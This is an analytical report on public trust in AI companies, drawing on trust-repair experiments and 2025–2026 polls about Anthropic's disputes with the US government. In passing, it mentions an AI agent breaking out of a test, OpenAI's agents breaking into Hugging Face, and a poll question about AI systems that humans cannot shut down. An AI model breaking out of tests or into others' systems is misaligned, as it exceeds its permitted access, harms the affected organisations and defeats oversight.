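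The partner was fictional, and the experimenters had scripted its choices. All 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, saw it return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Half of them received a note before each of the first two rounds promising to return $12, so the partner had also lied to them. Before the third round, some participants received an apology, some a promise to return $9 every time, some both and some neither.

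Participants whose partner had been selfish without lying trusted the partner again once it behaved well. Those whose partner had lied did not fully regain trust. They were an estimated 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in round 6, even after three fair rounds. After the last round, participants rated their partner from 1 to 7 on qualities such as honesty and reliability. Among those who had received neither an apology nor a promise, the average rating was 3.5 if the partner had only been selfish and 2.2 if it had also lied.

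When the partner had not lied, a promise made participants 58 points more likely to pass the money in round 3. This advantage shrank to 35 points in round 4 and 15 in round 5, and the estimated long-run advantage was zero, because participants who got no promise saw the same good behaviour and caught up. After a lie, the same promise added only about 7 points in round 3. An apology without a promise made no significant difference. The apology in Kim and colleagues' experiment included a promise that the error would not happen again, which may be why it worked.

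Lying was also profitable at first. In the first two rounds, a partner who lied would have earned an average of $12.10 a round, compared with $8.53 for one who was merely selfish. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48, and would have been about $3 behind after six rounds.

A company that makes a safety pledge it does not intend to keep is lying. It gains trust early and has more to lose later than a company that promised nothing. A company that openly drops a pledge, as Anthropic did with part of its scaling policy, has not lied in this way, but people who relied on the pledge may not care about the difference.

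In the game, participants learned each round what the partner would have returned, even when they had kept their money. A customer who has cancelled a subscription does not get this information. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this feature favours the recovery of trust and that trust may return less fully in other settings.

### When one AI system's failure counts against others

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested for spillover between AI systems in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read a news story, adapted from a real one, about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose hours of home care the state had cut. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person, respectively, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average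 was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people seeing AI systems as largely interchangeable. People tend to think one algorithm's mistake reveals more about other algorithms than a careless clerk in Arkansas reveals about a clerk in Kentucky. The gap nearly disappeared when participants read that different contractors had trained the algorithms and that the systems had little in common. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

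These experiments measured how reactions to machines and people differ. Every group read about a failure, so the results can't show how much one algorithm's mistake lowers confidence in the next. Some of the gap might exist because people already expected more mistakes from algorithms, although that would not explain why a sentence about different contractors removed the gap.

Another of their experiments, with 299 participants, is the most relevant to companies. It compared how far people generalised the same failure from one algorithm to another, one person to another, and one brand to another. Participants' average rating of the likelihood of a second failure was 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. They mostly blamed the brand's failure on people's decisions. If this applies to AI developers, how far the damage spreads depends on whether the public blames the technology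 or the company's managers. An AI agent that breaks out of a test should lower trust in other companies' agents too, while a company that fires its safety researchers should mostly hurt itself.

However, the failures in these studies were wrong benefit payments by obscure government software, while millions of people now know chatbots by name. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude may have firm views about how they differ, which should reduce the spillover. Companies can encourage such views by advertising their safeguards. But the participants who stopped generalising had read a neutral statement that the algorithms were different, and a company's advertisement would probably persuade fewer people.

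*Human Learning about AI* (2024) found in experiments that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty and treat failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that the system is bad overall. If people judge safety failures the same way, a jailbreak that an amateur could find may hurt a company's reputation more than a sophisticated one, regardless of which is more dangerous.

### From the laboratory to real companies

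*How do leaders repair trust?*, a study of the scandal over British politicians' expenses, objects that earlier experiments on trust repair used undergraduates and studied breaches of trust without their context. The use of undergraduates may be the less serious problem, because at least one effect varied little between groups of participants. Longoni and colleagues found almost the same gap between algorithm and person among online volunteers (0.48 points), in a sample that matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity (0.51), and among people who worked or had trained in technology (0.52).

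The objection that laboratory experiments leave out context is harder to dismiss. In *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, a theoretical paper about employees' trust in their employer, Gillespie and Dietz describe what is missing. Many people contribute to an organisation's failures and share the blame, whereas the accused person in an experiment knows exactly what she did. An organisation also acts in public over months, while regulators and journalists get involved, and one statement rarely settles the matter. Gillespie and Dietz argue that a company has to change its managers' conduct, incentives and rules together, because employees who already suspect it will notice any inconsistency.

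Gillespie and Dietz reject denial as a credible response, which puts them at odds with the experiment on the tax accountant. Part of the reason is that their framework applies once people have concluded that the organisation failed, whereas the accountant faced an unproven accusation. A company in a contested safety incident also faces an unproven accusation. Denial may be reasonable while the facts are in doubt but disastrous after an investigator publishes internal emails.

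Their advice on outside controls reflects how little people learn about a company's character from what it is forced to do. Experiments they cite, including one with consumers, suggest that monitoring and penalties restore more trust when a company adopts them voluntarily than when someone imposes them. An AI developer that invites inspectors before any law requires it should therefore regain more trust than one that admits them under a court order, unless the public suspects it is trying to prevent a stricter law.

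Evidence from real organisations is thinner. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, in *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, studied a British utility company after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. They discuss the merits of open investigation, accurate explanation, apology, penance and reform. The case helps in judging whether apology is feasible after dishonesty, but it is a weak test of whether apology works better than denial, because a single case cannot show what would have happened if the company had denied everything.

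Effects measured in the laboratory are also likely to be smaller among the public, because most people, unlike the participants, don't hear the whole story. If an apology raises trust by 10 points among people who hear it, and a quarter of the public hears it, average trust rises by 2.5 points. That is well below the 4.4 points by which two polls of 1,000 people can differ by chance.

The experiments also used neutral accusers. Participants in the accountant study had no political reason to support or oppose the accountant's former employer, who accused her. When the accuser is the president or the defence secretary, many people will decide whom to believe before they hear the company's reply.

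### What the experiments can show about duration

These experiments were too short to show how many weeks or months a change in trust takes to fade. Kim and colleagues' students gave their ratings in a single sitting, as did the people who read about Arkansas, and the money game took about an hour and a half. Schweitzer and colleagues use "long-term trust" to mean the level at which a curve fitted to a few rounds flattens out. They estimate the lasting damage from a lie at 37 points, with a standard error of 17, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 70 points.

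The game is more useful for showing what recovery depends on. Trust returned as participants watched the partner behave well over repeated rounds. The public may see an AI company's integrity tested only once or twice a year, so the equivalent of five fair rounds could take years, and a new failure may come first. Schweitzer and colleagues suspect that a second betrayal would do far more damage than the first, though they did not test this.

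Forgetting could make trust return faster, but it could also erode any trust a company gained by standing firm. None of the experiments gave participants time to forget. Bayes' rule doesn't account for forgetting either, so the voter who reached 63% should stay there until he learns something new. If he learns that new customers have replaced the lost contract, he may conclude that an insincere company would also have refused, and his belief should then fall to 36% although the company has done nothing since. Strictly, only gains that the company could have foreseen should count against it, but a voter who reads that its sales have doubled may not make that distinction.

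## Polls on AI companies as a whole, 2025 to 2026

Polls can track public opinion for months, which the experiments could not do. They can show whether trust changed after a dispute only if pollsters asked the same question before and after it, and few did in 2025 and 2026. Most of those few asked about AI itself or businesses that use it, rather than the companies that build it.

### Trust before the disputes

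*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest survey from before the disputes became public. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025 on behalf of Anthropic, a party to the disputes. Anthropic and Pentagon officials were already at odds by then, but only in private, so the answers provide a baseline unaffected by the dispute. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

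Anthropic paid for the survey and published the results alongside its own policy proposals, which include mandatory outside testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous systems. Low trust in AI companies is a good argument for both, so the finding may have helped Anthropic, though AI companies otherwise have no obvious reason to advertise that people distrust them. The question was also demanding, since a person can trust a company to build a decent chatbot and still not want it steering the whole technology. The other 85% includes people who skipped the question or didn't know, so it would be wrong to say that 85% distrust AI companies.

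Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, which covers only random sampling error. YouGov's respondents come from an online panel. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes all opt-in panels from its comparison of AI polls, citing an opt-in poll in which one in five US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel. Careless or joking answers can inflate small percentages, so real trust in AI companies may have been lower than 15%.

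### AI companies beside other industries

The public rates many industries poorly. In YouGov's *Industry Evaluations*, US citizens rated 23 industries in December 2024, more than a year before the Pentagon refusal. Verasight, an American polling firm, asked a different question in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). On 18 and 19 June 2026, a week after the Fable 5 shutdown, it asked 1,690 adults whether each of eight kinds of company does more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of both.

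| Industry | More good, June 2026 | More harm, June 2026 | Positive rating, Dec 2024 | Negative rating, Dec 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and finance | 38% | 20% | 39% | 51% |
| Drug companies | 35% | 31% | 32% | 61% |
| AI companies | 27% | 37% | 37% | 49% |
| Oil and gas | 25% | 40% | 39% | 54% |
| Social media | 16% | 51% | 35% | 57% |
| Casinos and gambling | 10% | 60% | 15% | 75% |
| Tobacco | 7% | 75% | 15% | 77% |

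AI ranked near oil and gas in both polls, well ahead of gambling and tobacco. It seems to have lost ground to drug companies, which it beat by 5 points on positive ratings in 2024 and trailed by 8 in 2026. But the share with a negative view of drug companies halved over the same 18 months, more likely because Verasight offered a middle answer than because Americans warmed to the industry that much. About a third of respondents chose that answer for drug companies, and slightly more chose it for AI.

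Verasight also asked this question last, after others about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that humans can no longer shut down. Respondents therefore rated AI companies just after being reminded of the dangers of AI, with no similar reminder about casinos. The 2024 poll is the safer guide to how people viewed the industry. In that poll, 59% rated the technology industry positively, 22 points more than AI, so people already viewed AI less favourably than technology long before any dispute of 2026.

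Most Britons have a negative view of AI companies but dislike the tobacco and gambling industries much more, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Hale (2026) reported on 2 October, in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, that three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies. In January 2025, 18% of 5,697 British adults had a favourable view of companies that create AI models, according to YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025). Opinion may have worsened since then, but "not a fan" can include people with no strong feelings, so the two figures don't measure a change.

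### A worse year, then little change

Americans gave gloomier answers in spring 2026 than in 2025 to questions that pollsters asked in both years. Gallup and Bentley University ask people each year how much they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In May 2026, 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% a year earlier, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The fall is probably real but small, since chance could account for a change of roughly 3 points if the 2025 sample was about as large as the 3,270 people questioned in 2026. It ended two years of gradual improvement, but trust was still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

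Answers to blunter questions changed more. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, in which 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Answers to the questions closest to trust hardly changed over the same eleven months. About a fifth of people still thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, and about three-quarters still said businesses were not open enough about how they use AI.

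Quinnipiac asked the harm question again from 24 to 27 September and reported a figure of 53% in a release also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two polls had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, which combine to about 4.8 points for the difference between them. The true change from March to September could therefore be between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. The Fable 5 dispute, the Hugging Face break-in and the disclosure of OpenAI's Medicare breach all came between the polls, and together they did not raise the harm figure by more than a few points.

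The September poll also covered trust in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in them and 21% had some, while 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all. The combined 24% is not evidence of a recovery from Anthropic's 15%, because one question was about leaders in general and the other was about letting companies make the decisions.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change | Disputes in between |
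|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31%, 2025 | 27%, 4–11 May 2026 | −4 | Pentagon refusal |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 4–11 May 2026 | +8 | Pentagon refusal |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, 19–23 March 2026 | +11 | Pentagon refusal |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm in daily life | 55%, 19–23 March 2026 | 53%, 24–27 Sept 2026 | −2 | Fable 5, OpenAI's agents |

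In its best-known question about AI, Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited. Roser reports that 52% of Americans were more concerned in Pew's survey of 22 to 28 June 2026, and Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, gives 37% for 2021. This 15-point rise is less useful for understanding 2026 than its size suggests, because it covers four and a half years, including the arrival of ChatGPT, and Pew described AI differently in the first survey. Pew's question about confidence in AI companies is much closer to trust, and the overall answer did not change between 2024 and February 2026.

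Each figure also depends on the answer options, so polls can produce different results from a public with the same views. Only 9% of Pew's respondents were more excited than concerned, but 37% chose the middle answer. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* that offered only two sides, in which 42% said AI was good for society and 57% said it was bad.

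### Matching the polls to the disputes

The Pentagon refusal falls within the period when opinion worsened most, spring 2025 to spring 2026, so it could have contributed, but so could other events in that period. Surveys in January and March 2026 would have separated its effect from theirs, but the Gallup and Quinnipiac series have no polls between those two springs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, so some answered before Trump's post of 27 February and some after. Its published results, that 42% expected AI to harm the country over the next decade and 17% expected it to help, combine the two groups. Splitting the interviews by date would give a rough test of whether the blacklisting changed opinion, though people who answer a survey promptly differ from those who take weeks.

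Even a strong reaction to Anthropic's refusal might not change the average opinion of AI companies, because the public is divided over military AI and unlikely to move in one direction. In Quinnipiac's March poll, three weeks after the blacklisting, 51% opposed using AI to select military targets and 36% favoured it. On military surveillance for security purposes, 45% were in favour and 44% against. The poll did not ask about the domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic objected to.

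The results for young adults fit poorly with the view that the refusal drove the decline. Quinnipiac found that Gen Z, aged roughly 18 to 29, opposed AI target selection by 69% to 24%, so they should have been the group most likely to side with Anthropic. Yet Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI fell most in that age group, from 30% to 20%, and that the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Some may have been reacting to OpenAI's Pentagon deal, but it seems more likely that they were concerned about other things, above all work.

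### Jobs, data centres and party

Fear of job losses grew faster than distrust. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, a bigger change than on the harm question. In Gallup's, the share expecting fewer US jobs rose from 73% to 79% overall and from 62% to 75% among 18- to 29-year-olds, the age group that also lost the most trust. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that 53% worried that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work. Ipsos completed that survey on 8 June, the day before Anthropic released Fable 5.

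Jobs also affect how people judge the companies' intentions, which Mayer and colleagues called benevolence. When CBS News (2026) asked Americans in mid-May what AI companies were trying to do, 78% said they were trying to replace human workers, and the same share said they were trying to give themselves more power. But 71% also said the companies were trying to advance science and medicine, and 68% said they were trying to make tasks easier. Many people evidently think AI companies are trying to do useful things and replace workers as well. In Britain, 65% of the public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*.

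There are two problems with treating fear of job losses as the whole explanation. First, the fear was already widespread before 2026. *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (Ipsos, 2025) reports that 71% of respondents to an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Second, most workers weren't worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, though that was up from 21%. The timing and the ages fit the jobs explanation, but the published figures don't show that the people who became more worried about jobs are the ones who lost trust.

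Data centres are a weaker candidate. Opposition to having one nearby rose during 2026 across Annenberg's two waves and in Quinnipiac's polls, where it went from 65% in March to 72% in September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The most common reasons opponents chose in March were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). But general opinion of AI in Quinnipiac's polls held steady over those months, so opposition to local data centres can evidently grow without people changing their minds about AI.

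Party politics could more easily hide a reaction to a safety dispute than cause one. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew also found that Republicans' confidence in AI companies rose between 2024 and 2026, as one might expect after a president who champions AI took office. Gallup, however, found that Republicans' trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 41% to 35%, the biggest drop of any political group. The two pollsters start from different years and ask about different firms, so both could be right. If Republicans became more confident in AI companies after the 2024 election and less confident during 2025, a dispute in February 2026 is unlikely to have caused either change.

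Gallup's polls show no steady decline in opinion of AI before 2026. The overall share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among young adults, it was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 9-point increase among young adults in 2025 came before any of the disputes, and the 11-point increase in 2026 was only slightly larger.

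### When the companies themselves raise the alarm

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of other leading AI companies backed him. The Reuters story *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. It found that 69% had followed the news of AI companies asking for slower development and more oversight, while 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be bad. Most respondents (73%) said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since Ipsos began asking in March.

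The rise of about 4 points made headlines, but it could be chance, since each poll has a margin of error of 3 points. Even a real rise would be hard to interpret, because people who believe Amodei's warnings should become more worried about AI. More worry might therefore mean that the company has become more credible. Polls that ask only how people feel about AI don't distinguish this from a loss of trust.

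Verasight's June survey gives some evidence of which is more common. Asked why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry, 43% of respondents said mainly to help themselves by shaping the rules and shutting out competitors, 9% said mainly to protect the public, and 15% said both equally. The other third were not sure. People who see the proposals as self-serving will probably give little weight to a company's warnings about danger. Far more people agree with the warnings than trust the companies giving them. In an AP-NORC poll in October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, as Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports.

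### A break or a slow decline

None of the repeated polls shows a sudden change that coincides with a single incident, and "slow decline" doesn't describe them well either. Quinnipiac's three readings, 44%, 55% and 53%, suggest a rise some time before late March 2026 and little change afterward. Polls eleven months apart can't show whether the rise was sudden or whether it came before or after 27 February. The Reuters/Ipsos polls are frequent enough to date a change to within weeks, but they began in March, after the Pentagon refusal, and the rise from August to September could be due to chance.

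The flat poll results after March are evidence against a large and lasting effect of the summer's incidents. They are much weaker evidence against a modest effect, because a shift among only the people who followed a dispute could change the national figure too little for two Quinnipiac polls to detect. An effect that lasted six weeks and faded by September would also not show up in these polls.

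Poll questions about companies' ability and character, which safety disputes put in doubt, came late. On 25 September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked Britons about ability: whether AI companies could control their models and stop people using them to hack confidential data. On 13 November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about character. Both polls came after the Pentagon refusal, the Fable 5 dispute and the Hugging Face break-in, so they can serve as a baseline only for later events.

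## Polls on Anthropic and the government during and after the two clashes

Only a few polls in 2026 asked about Anthropic by name or about its disputes with the government, and two of them seem to contradict each other. In a February poll, a majority of Americans thought AI companies should be free to limit what the military does with their products. In a June poll, twice as many Americans trusted the government as trusted Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe.

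### February: support for the limits

The polling company Morning Consult questioned 1,976 US adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. That was the day after Hegseth's ultimatum and the day before Amodei publicly rejected it. The answers in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) therefore show what people thought of Anthropic while it was under threat, but not how they reacted to its refusal.

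Sixty-seven percent said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. When Morning Consult made people choose, a smaller share, 53%, said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. The 53% figure is the better guide to public opinion because people readily agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't given an alternative.

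Most respondents also shared Amodei's two worries. Three-quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, and 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, while 30% called it necessary for safety. But people who liked the limits did not necessarily trust the companies setting them. When asked whom they trusted most on AI decisions, 14% chose AI companies and 14% chose the military. The top choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, with 22%, and 25% were not sure.

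Only 12% of respondents had heard a lot about the dispute, while 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Among those who knew of it, 50% thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach and 35% thought it was necessary for national security. ITIF also published figures of 47% and 29% for this question without saying whom they covered, so headlines with different numbers may come from the same poll.

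### March: the parties take sides

The next poll came after Trump's order to stop using Claude and Anthropic's formal designation as a supply chain risk. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,541 registered voters, conducted from 8 to 12 March. The pollster described the dispute to all respondents and asked whose position they were closer to. 47% chose Anthropic, 31% chose Hegseth and his department, and 21% were not sure.

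Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Independents were much closer to Democrats, favoring Anthropic by 60% to 17%. Even voters from military families leaned towards Anthropic, by 44% to 35%. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic held across party lines, which is hard to reconcile with the Republican result.

Two weeks earlier, Republicans who knew of the dispute had been almost evenly split, with 44% thinking a penalty necessary and 39% thinking it overreach. The change is probably partly because Trump and Hegseth had since told Republicans which side was theirs. But Republicans were already inclined to side with the government when asked about its powers. On 25 February, Morning Consult had found that they favoured, by 54% to 29%, using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply. Change Research also named Hegseth in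 its question, which would have widened the gap between the parties even if nobody had changed their mind.

Democrats were also more likely to know who Anthropic was. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters from 13 to 20 March, in which 47% had heard of Anthropic and 74% of OpenAI. Awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, about 12 points higher among men than women, and 26 points higher among people with a postgraduate degree than those who had not gone beyond high school. The survey included an invented company, Moros, which only 1.8% claimed to know, so bluffing did not inflate the figures much.

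Nearly three weeks after Claude topped the US app download chart, as Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported, more than half of voters still did not recognise the name of its maker, Anthropic.

### June: more trust in the government

Verasight ran its June survey while the government's export controls were keeping Fable 5 offline. It asked 1,690 people whom they would trust more, if they had to pick, to determine whether the model was safe. The US government got 30% and Anthropic got 14%, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The government's 16-point lead is well above the roughly 4-point gap that chance could produce in a sample of this size.

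Verasight then asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies. Forty-nine percent said the government, 15% said the companies, and 35% were not sure.

Republicans trusted the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Democrats also trusted the government more, though by a smaller margin. The Democratic result is the most surprising in the poll, because Democrats had sided with Anthropic by almost twenty to one in March and Trump was still president.

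| Question | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have a responsibility to set limits | ITIF, 25 Feb | 67% | 73% | 65% |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses | ITIF, 25 Feb | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| Penalising Anthropic is overreach (people aware of the dispute) | ITIF, 25 Feb | 50% | 57% | 39% |
| Use emergency laws to force companies to comply | ITIF, 25 Feb | 35% | 28% | 54% |
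| Closer to Anthropic than to Hegseth | Change Research, 8–12 March | 47% | 78% | 14% |
| Government should have the final say on safety | Verasight, 18–19 June | 49% | 53% | 52% |

### Why the answers reversed

Public opinion may not have reversed, since a person who wants powerful AI tightly controlled would side with the company in February and the government in June. Similarly, most people who admired a drugmaker for refusing to supply its products for executions would still expect it to obey a recall.

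Other answers in the June poll support this reading. In that poll, 81% of respondents wanted the federal government to have the power to block an AI system found to pose a risk, and 89% wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before release. Adults under 30 were the most willing to give the government the final say, at 58%. Young adults had also been the most opposed to military AI in Quinnipiac's March poll. If they had simply been taking Anthropic's side, they should have been the least willing to give the government the final say.

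The wording could also account for much of the difference. The February question was about a company's right to refuse certain uses of its product, while the June question was about who has the competence and honesty to tell whether a model is safe. Few people would let a company be the only judge of its products' safety, even if they liked the company.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results from another Morning Consult survey, of 1,048 US adults on 6 May, about who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. The share who said AI companies could be trusted was 14 points lower than the share who said they could not. For the federal government, the gap was 28 points. The government was trusted much less than AI companies to use AI, though six weeks later Verasight found it well ahead of Anthropic on trust to judge safety.

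The questions also named different opponents. Change Research set Anthropic against Pete Hegseth, whom few Democrats would support on any issue. Verasight set it against "the U.S. government", which a Democrat might take to mean the civil servants who test models. In the same survey, Verasight tested the effect of naming a politician. It told half the respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, had proposed making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. Republican support was 59% without the name and 48% with it. With perhaps 280 Republicans in each half, the 11-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce, but it is in the expected direction.

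Verasight's question order probably also helped the government. Respondents reached the question about Anthropic right after questions about the dangers of AI and AI companies' motives for proposing regulations, so a company vouching for its own product might not have looked very credible.

Differences between the samples are the weakest explanation. Both pollsters questioned adults online and weighted the results to match the population, but Verasight also weighted by party and 2024 vote, which Morning Consult did not list among its adjustments. A different mix of Democrats and Republicans could move a result by a few points, but it could not explain the difference between the February and June answers, because in June more than half of each party wanted the government to have the final say.

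Anthropic may also have lost trust between February and June because of the Fable 5 dispute. These polls cannot show whether it did, because neither pollster repeated the other's question. The share of people who trusted Anthropic to judge a model's safety might have been 14% in February as well as in June. Neither poll measured Anthropic's credibility, because neither asked whether people believed its account of events, for example that the jailbreak was narrow or that the company never refused to fix the model.

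A pollster could settle the matter fairly cheaply by splitting a sample, as Verasight did for the Sanders proposal. Half the respondents would read that a company had refused a government request to loosen its safeguards, and the other half would read that it had refused a government request to withdraw a model. Everyone would then answer the same question about how much they trusted the company.

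Even that would leave out how people interpret a dispute they have followed for months. *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, said the June action looked like payback for the February refusal. Anyone who agreed had a reason to distrust the government's judgment of Fable 5. The June result suggests that this view either did not reach many Democrats or did not persuade them.

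### Reputation rankings and the chief executives

Anthropic's best-known favorable poll result is from the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this was Anthropic's first appearance in the ranking. Anthropic's score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats, while OpenAI's was 12 points higher among Republicans.

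Axios published the ranking on 19 May, so it is easy to take it for the public's verdict on the Pentagon refusal. But The Harris Poll (2026) collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March. Fourteen of those nineteen days came before Trump's post of 27 February, so most of the ratings were probably in before the blacklisting. This may also explain how Anthropic could have almost no partisan gap in this survey and an enormous one in Change Research's poll a week later. The public had nominated the companies earlier still, in a December 2025 survey of 6,226 adults described by Giles (2026), in *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*

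The ranking is also less precise than it looks. Only people who said they were familiar with a company rated it, about 325 for each one, according to Axios (2026). Scores are also close together, so a small change can move a company many places. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) reported that Microsoft ranked 18th that year with a score of 77.5 and OpenAI ranked 68th with 71.8. At that spacing, a one-point change could move a company about nine places. Still, OpenAI's identical rank in 2024 and 2026 suggests that its general reputation had not collapsed by early March.

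A smaller study ranked the two companies' products in the opposite order. In May, 302 US adults gave Claude a reputation score of 47.4 and ChatGPT 58.3, according to Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*. The sample was very small, and respondents rated chatbots, whereas the Harris survey asked about companies. Morning Consult put awareness of Claude at only 32%, so few respondents can have known much about it. Neither ranking is good evidence about the effect of a dispute.

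Anthropic's worst result came in August, from a survey in which the broadcaster CNBC and the research company Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. A majority distrusted each of the nine. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports distrust of 81% for Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir, 69% for Altman and 65% for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the lowest of the nine. More than three in four distrusted Amodei, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026).

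On these numbers, young people trusted the head of Anthropic, which had defied the Pentagon, less than Altman, whose company took the contract. They were polled a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* reported about 75% distrust for Altman as well, which would remove the difference. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because TechSpot reported that 31% trusted Altman, making him the second most trusted of the nine.

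The trust and distrust figures add up to 100% for both Altman (31% and 69%) and Nadella (35% and 65%). The survey therefore seems to have had no "no opinion" option, and someone who had never heard of Amodei would probably have chosen "don't trust". In a poll published in January by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, 44% of about 1,800 respondents had no opinion of Altman, 26% had a favourable one and 30% had an unfavourable one. The favourable share was close to the 31% of young people who trusted him in August, so the missing option could explain most of the difference between the 30% with an unfavourable opinion and the 69% who distrusted him.

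The same problem is probably worse for Amodei, whose company fewer people know. The August survey is good evidence that few young Americans were willing to vouch for him, but not that three-quarters of them had formed a negative opinion of him.

### What the repeated measures show

Commercial brand trackers come closest to showing whether either dispute had a lasting effect. Morning Consult asks Americans every day whether they trust thousands of brands to do the right thing. Laughlin reports that between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust (trust minus distrust) rose by 1.4 points for Anthropic and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI. It rose by 6 points for Google's chatbot Gemini, which was not involved in either dispute.

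Anthropic's rise could easily be chance. Morning Consult surveys at most 5,000 people a month about any brand in one country, and even with that many, two readings of Anthropic's net trust could differ by about 2 points with no change in opinion. The comparison therefore shows no sign of a large gain two months after the Pentagon refusal. It would not show a jump in March that had faded by April, or a fall in 2025 that the refusal had reversed.

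The tracker also shows that few US adults had an opinion of Anthropic that could shift. In March and April, 17% trusted the company, 9% distrusted it and 73% had no opinion. The figures for OpenAI were 32%, 23% and 44%. Among people with an opinion, about 65% trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI, but the group with an opinion of Anthropic was much smaller and probably more Democratic.

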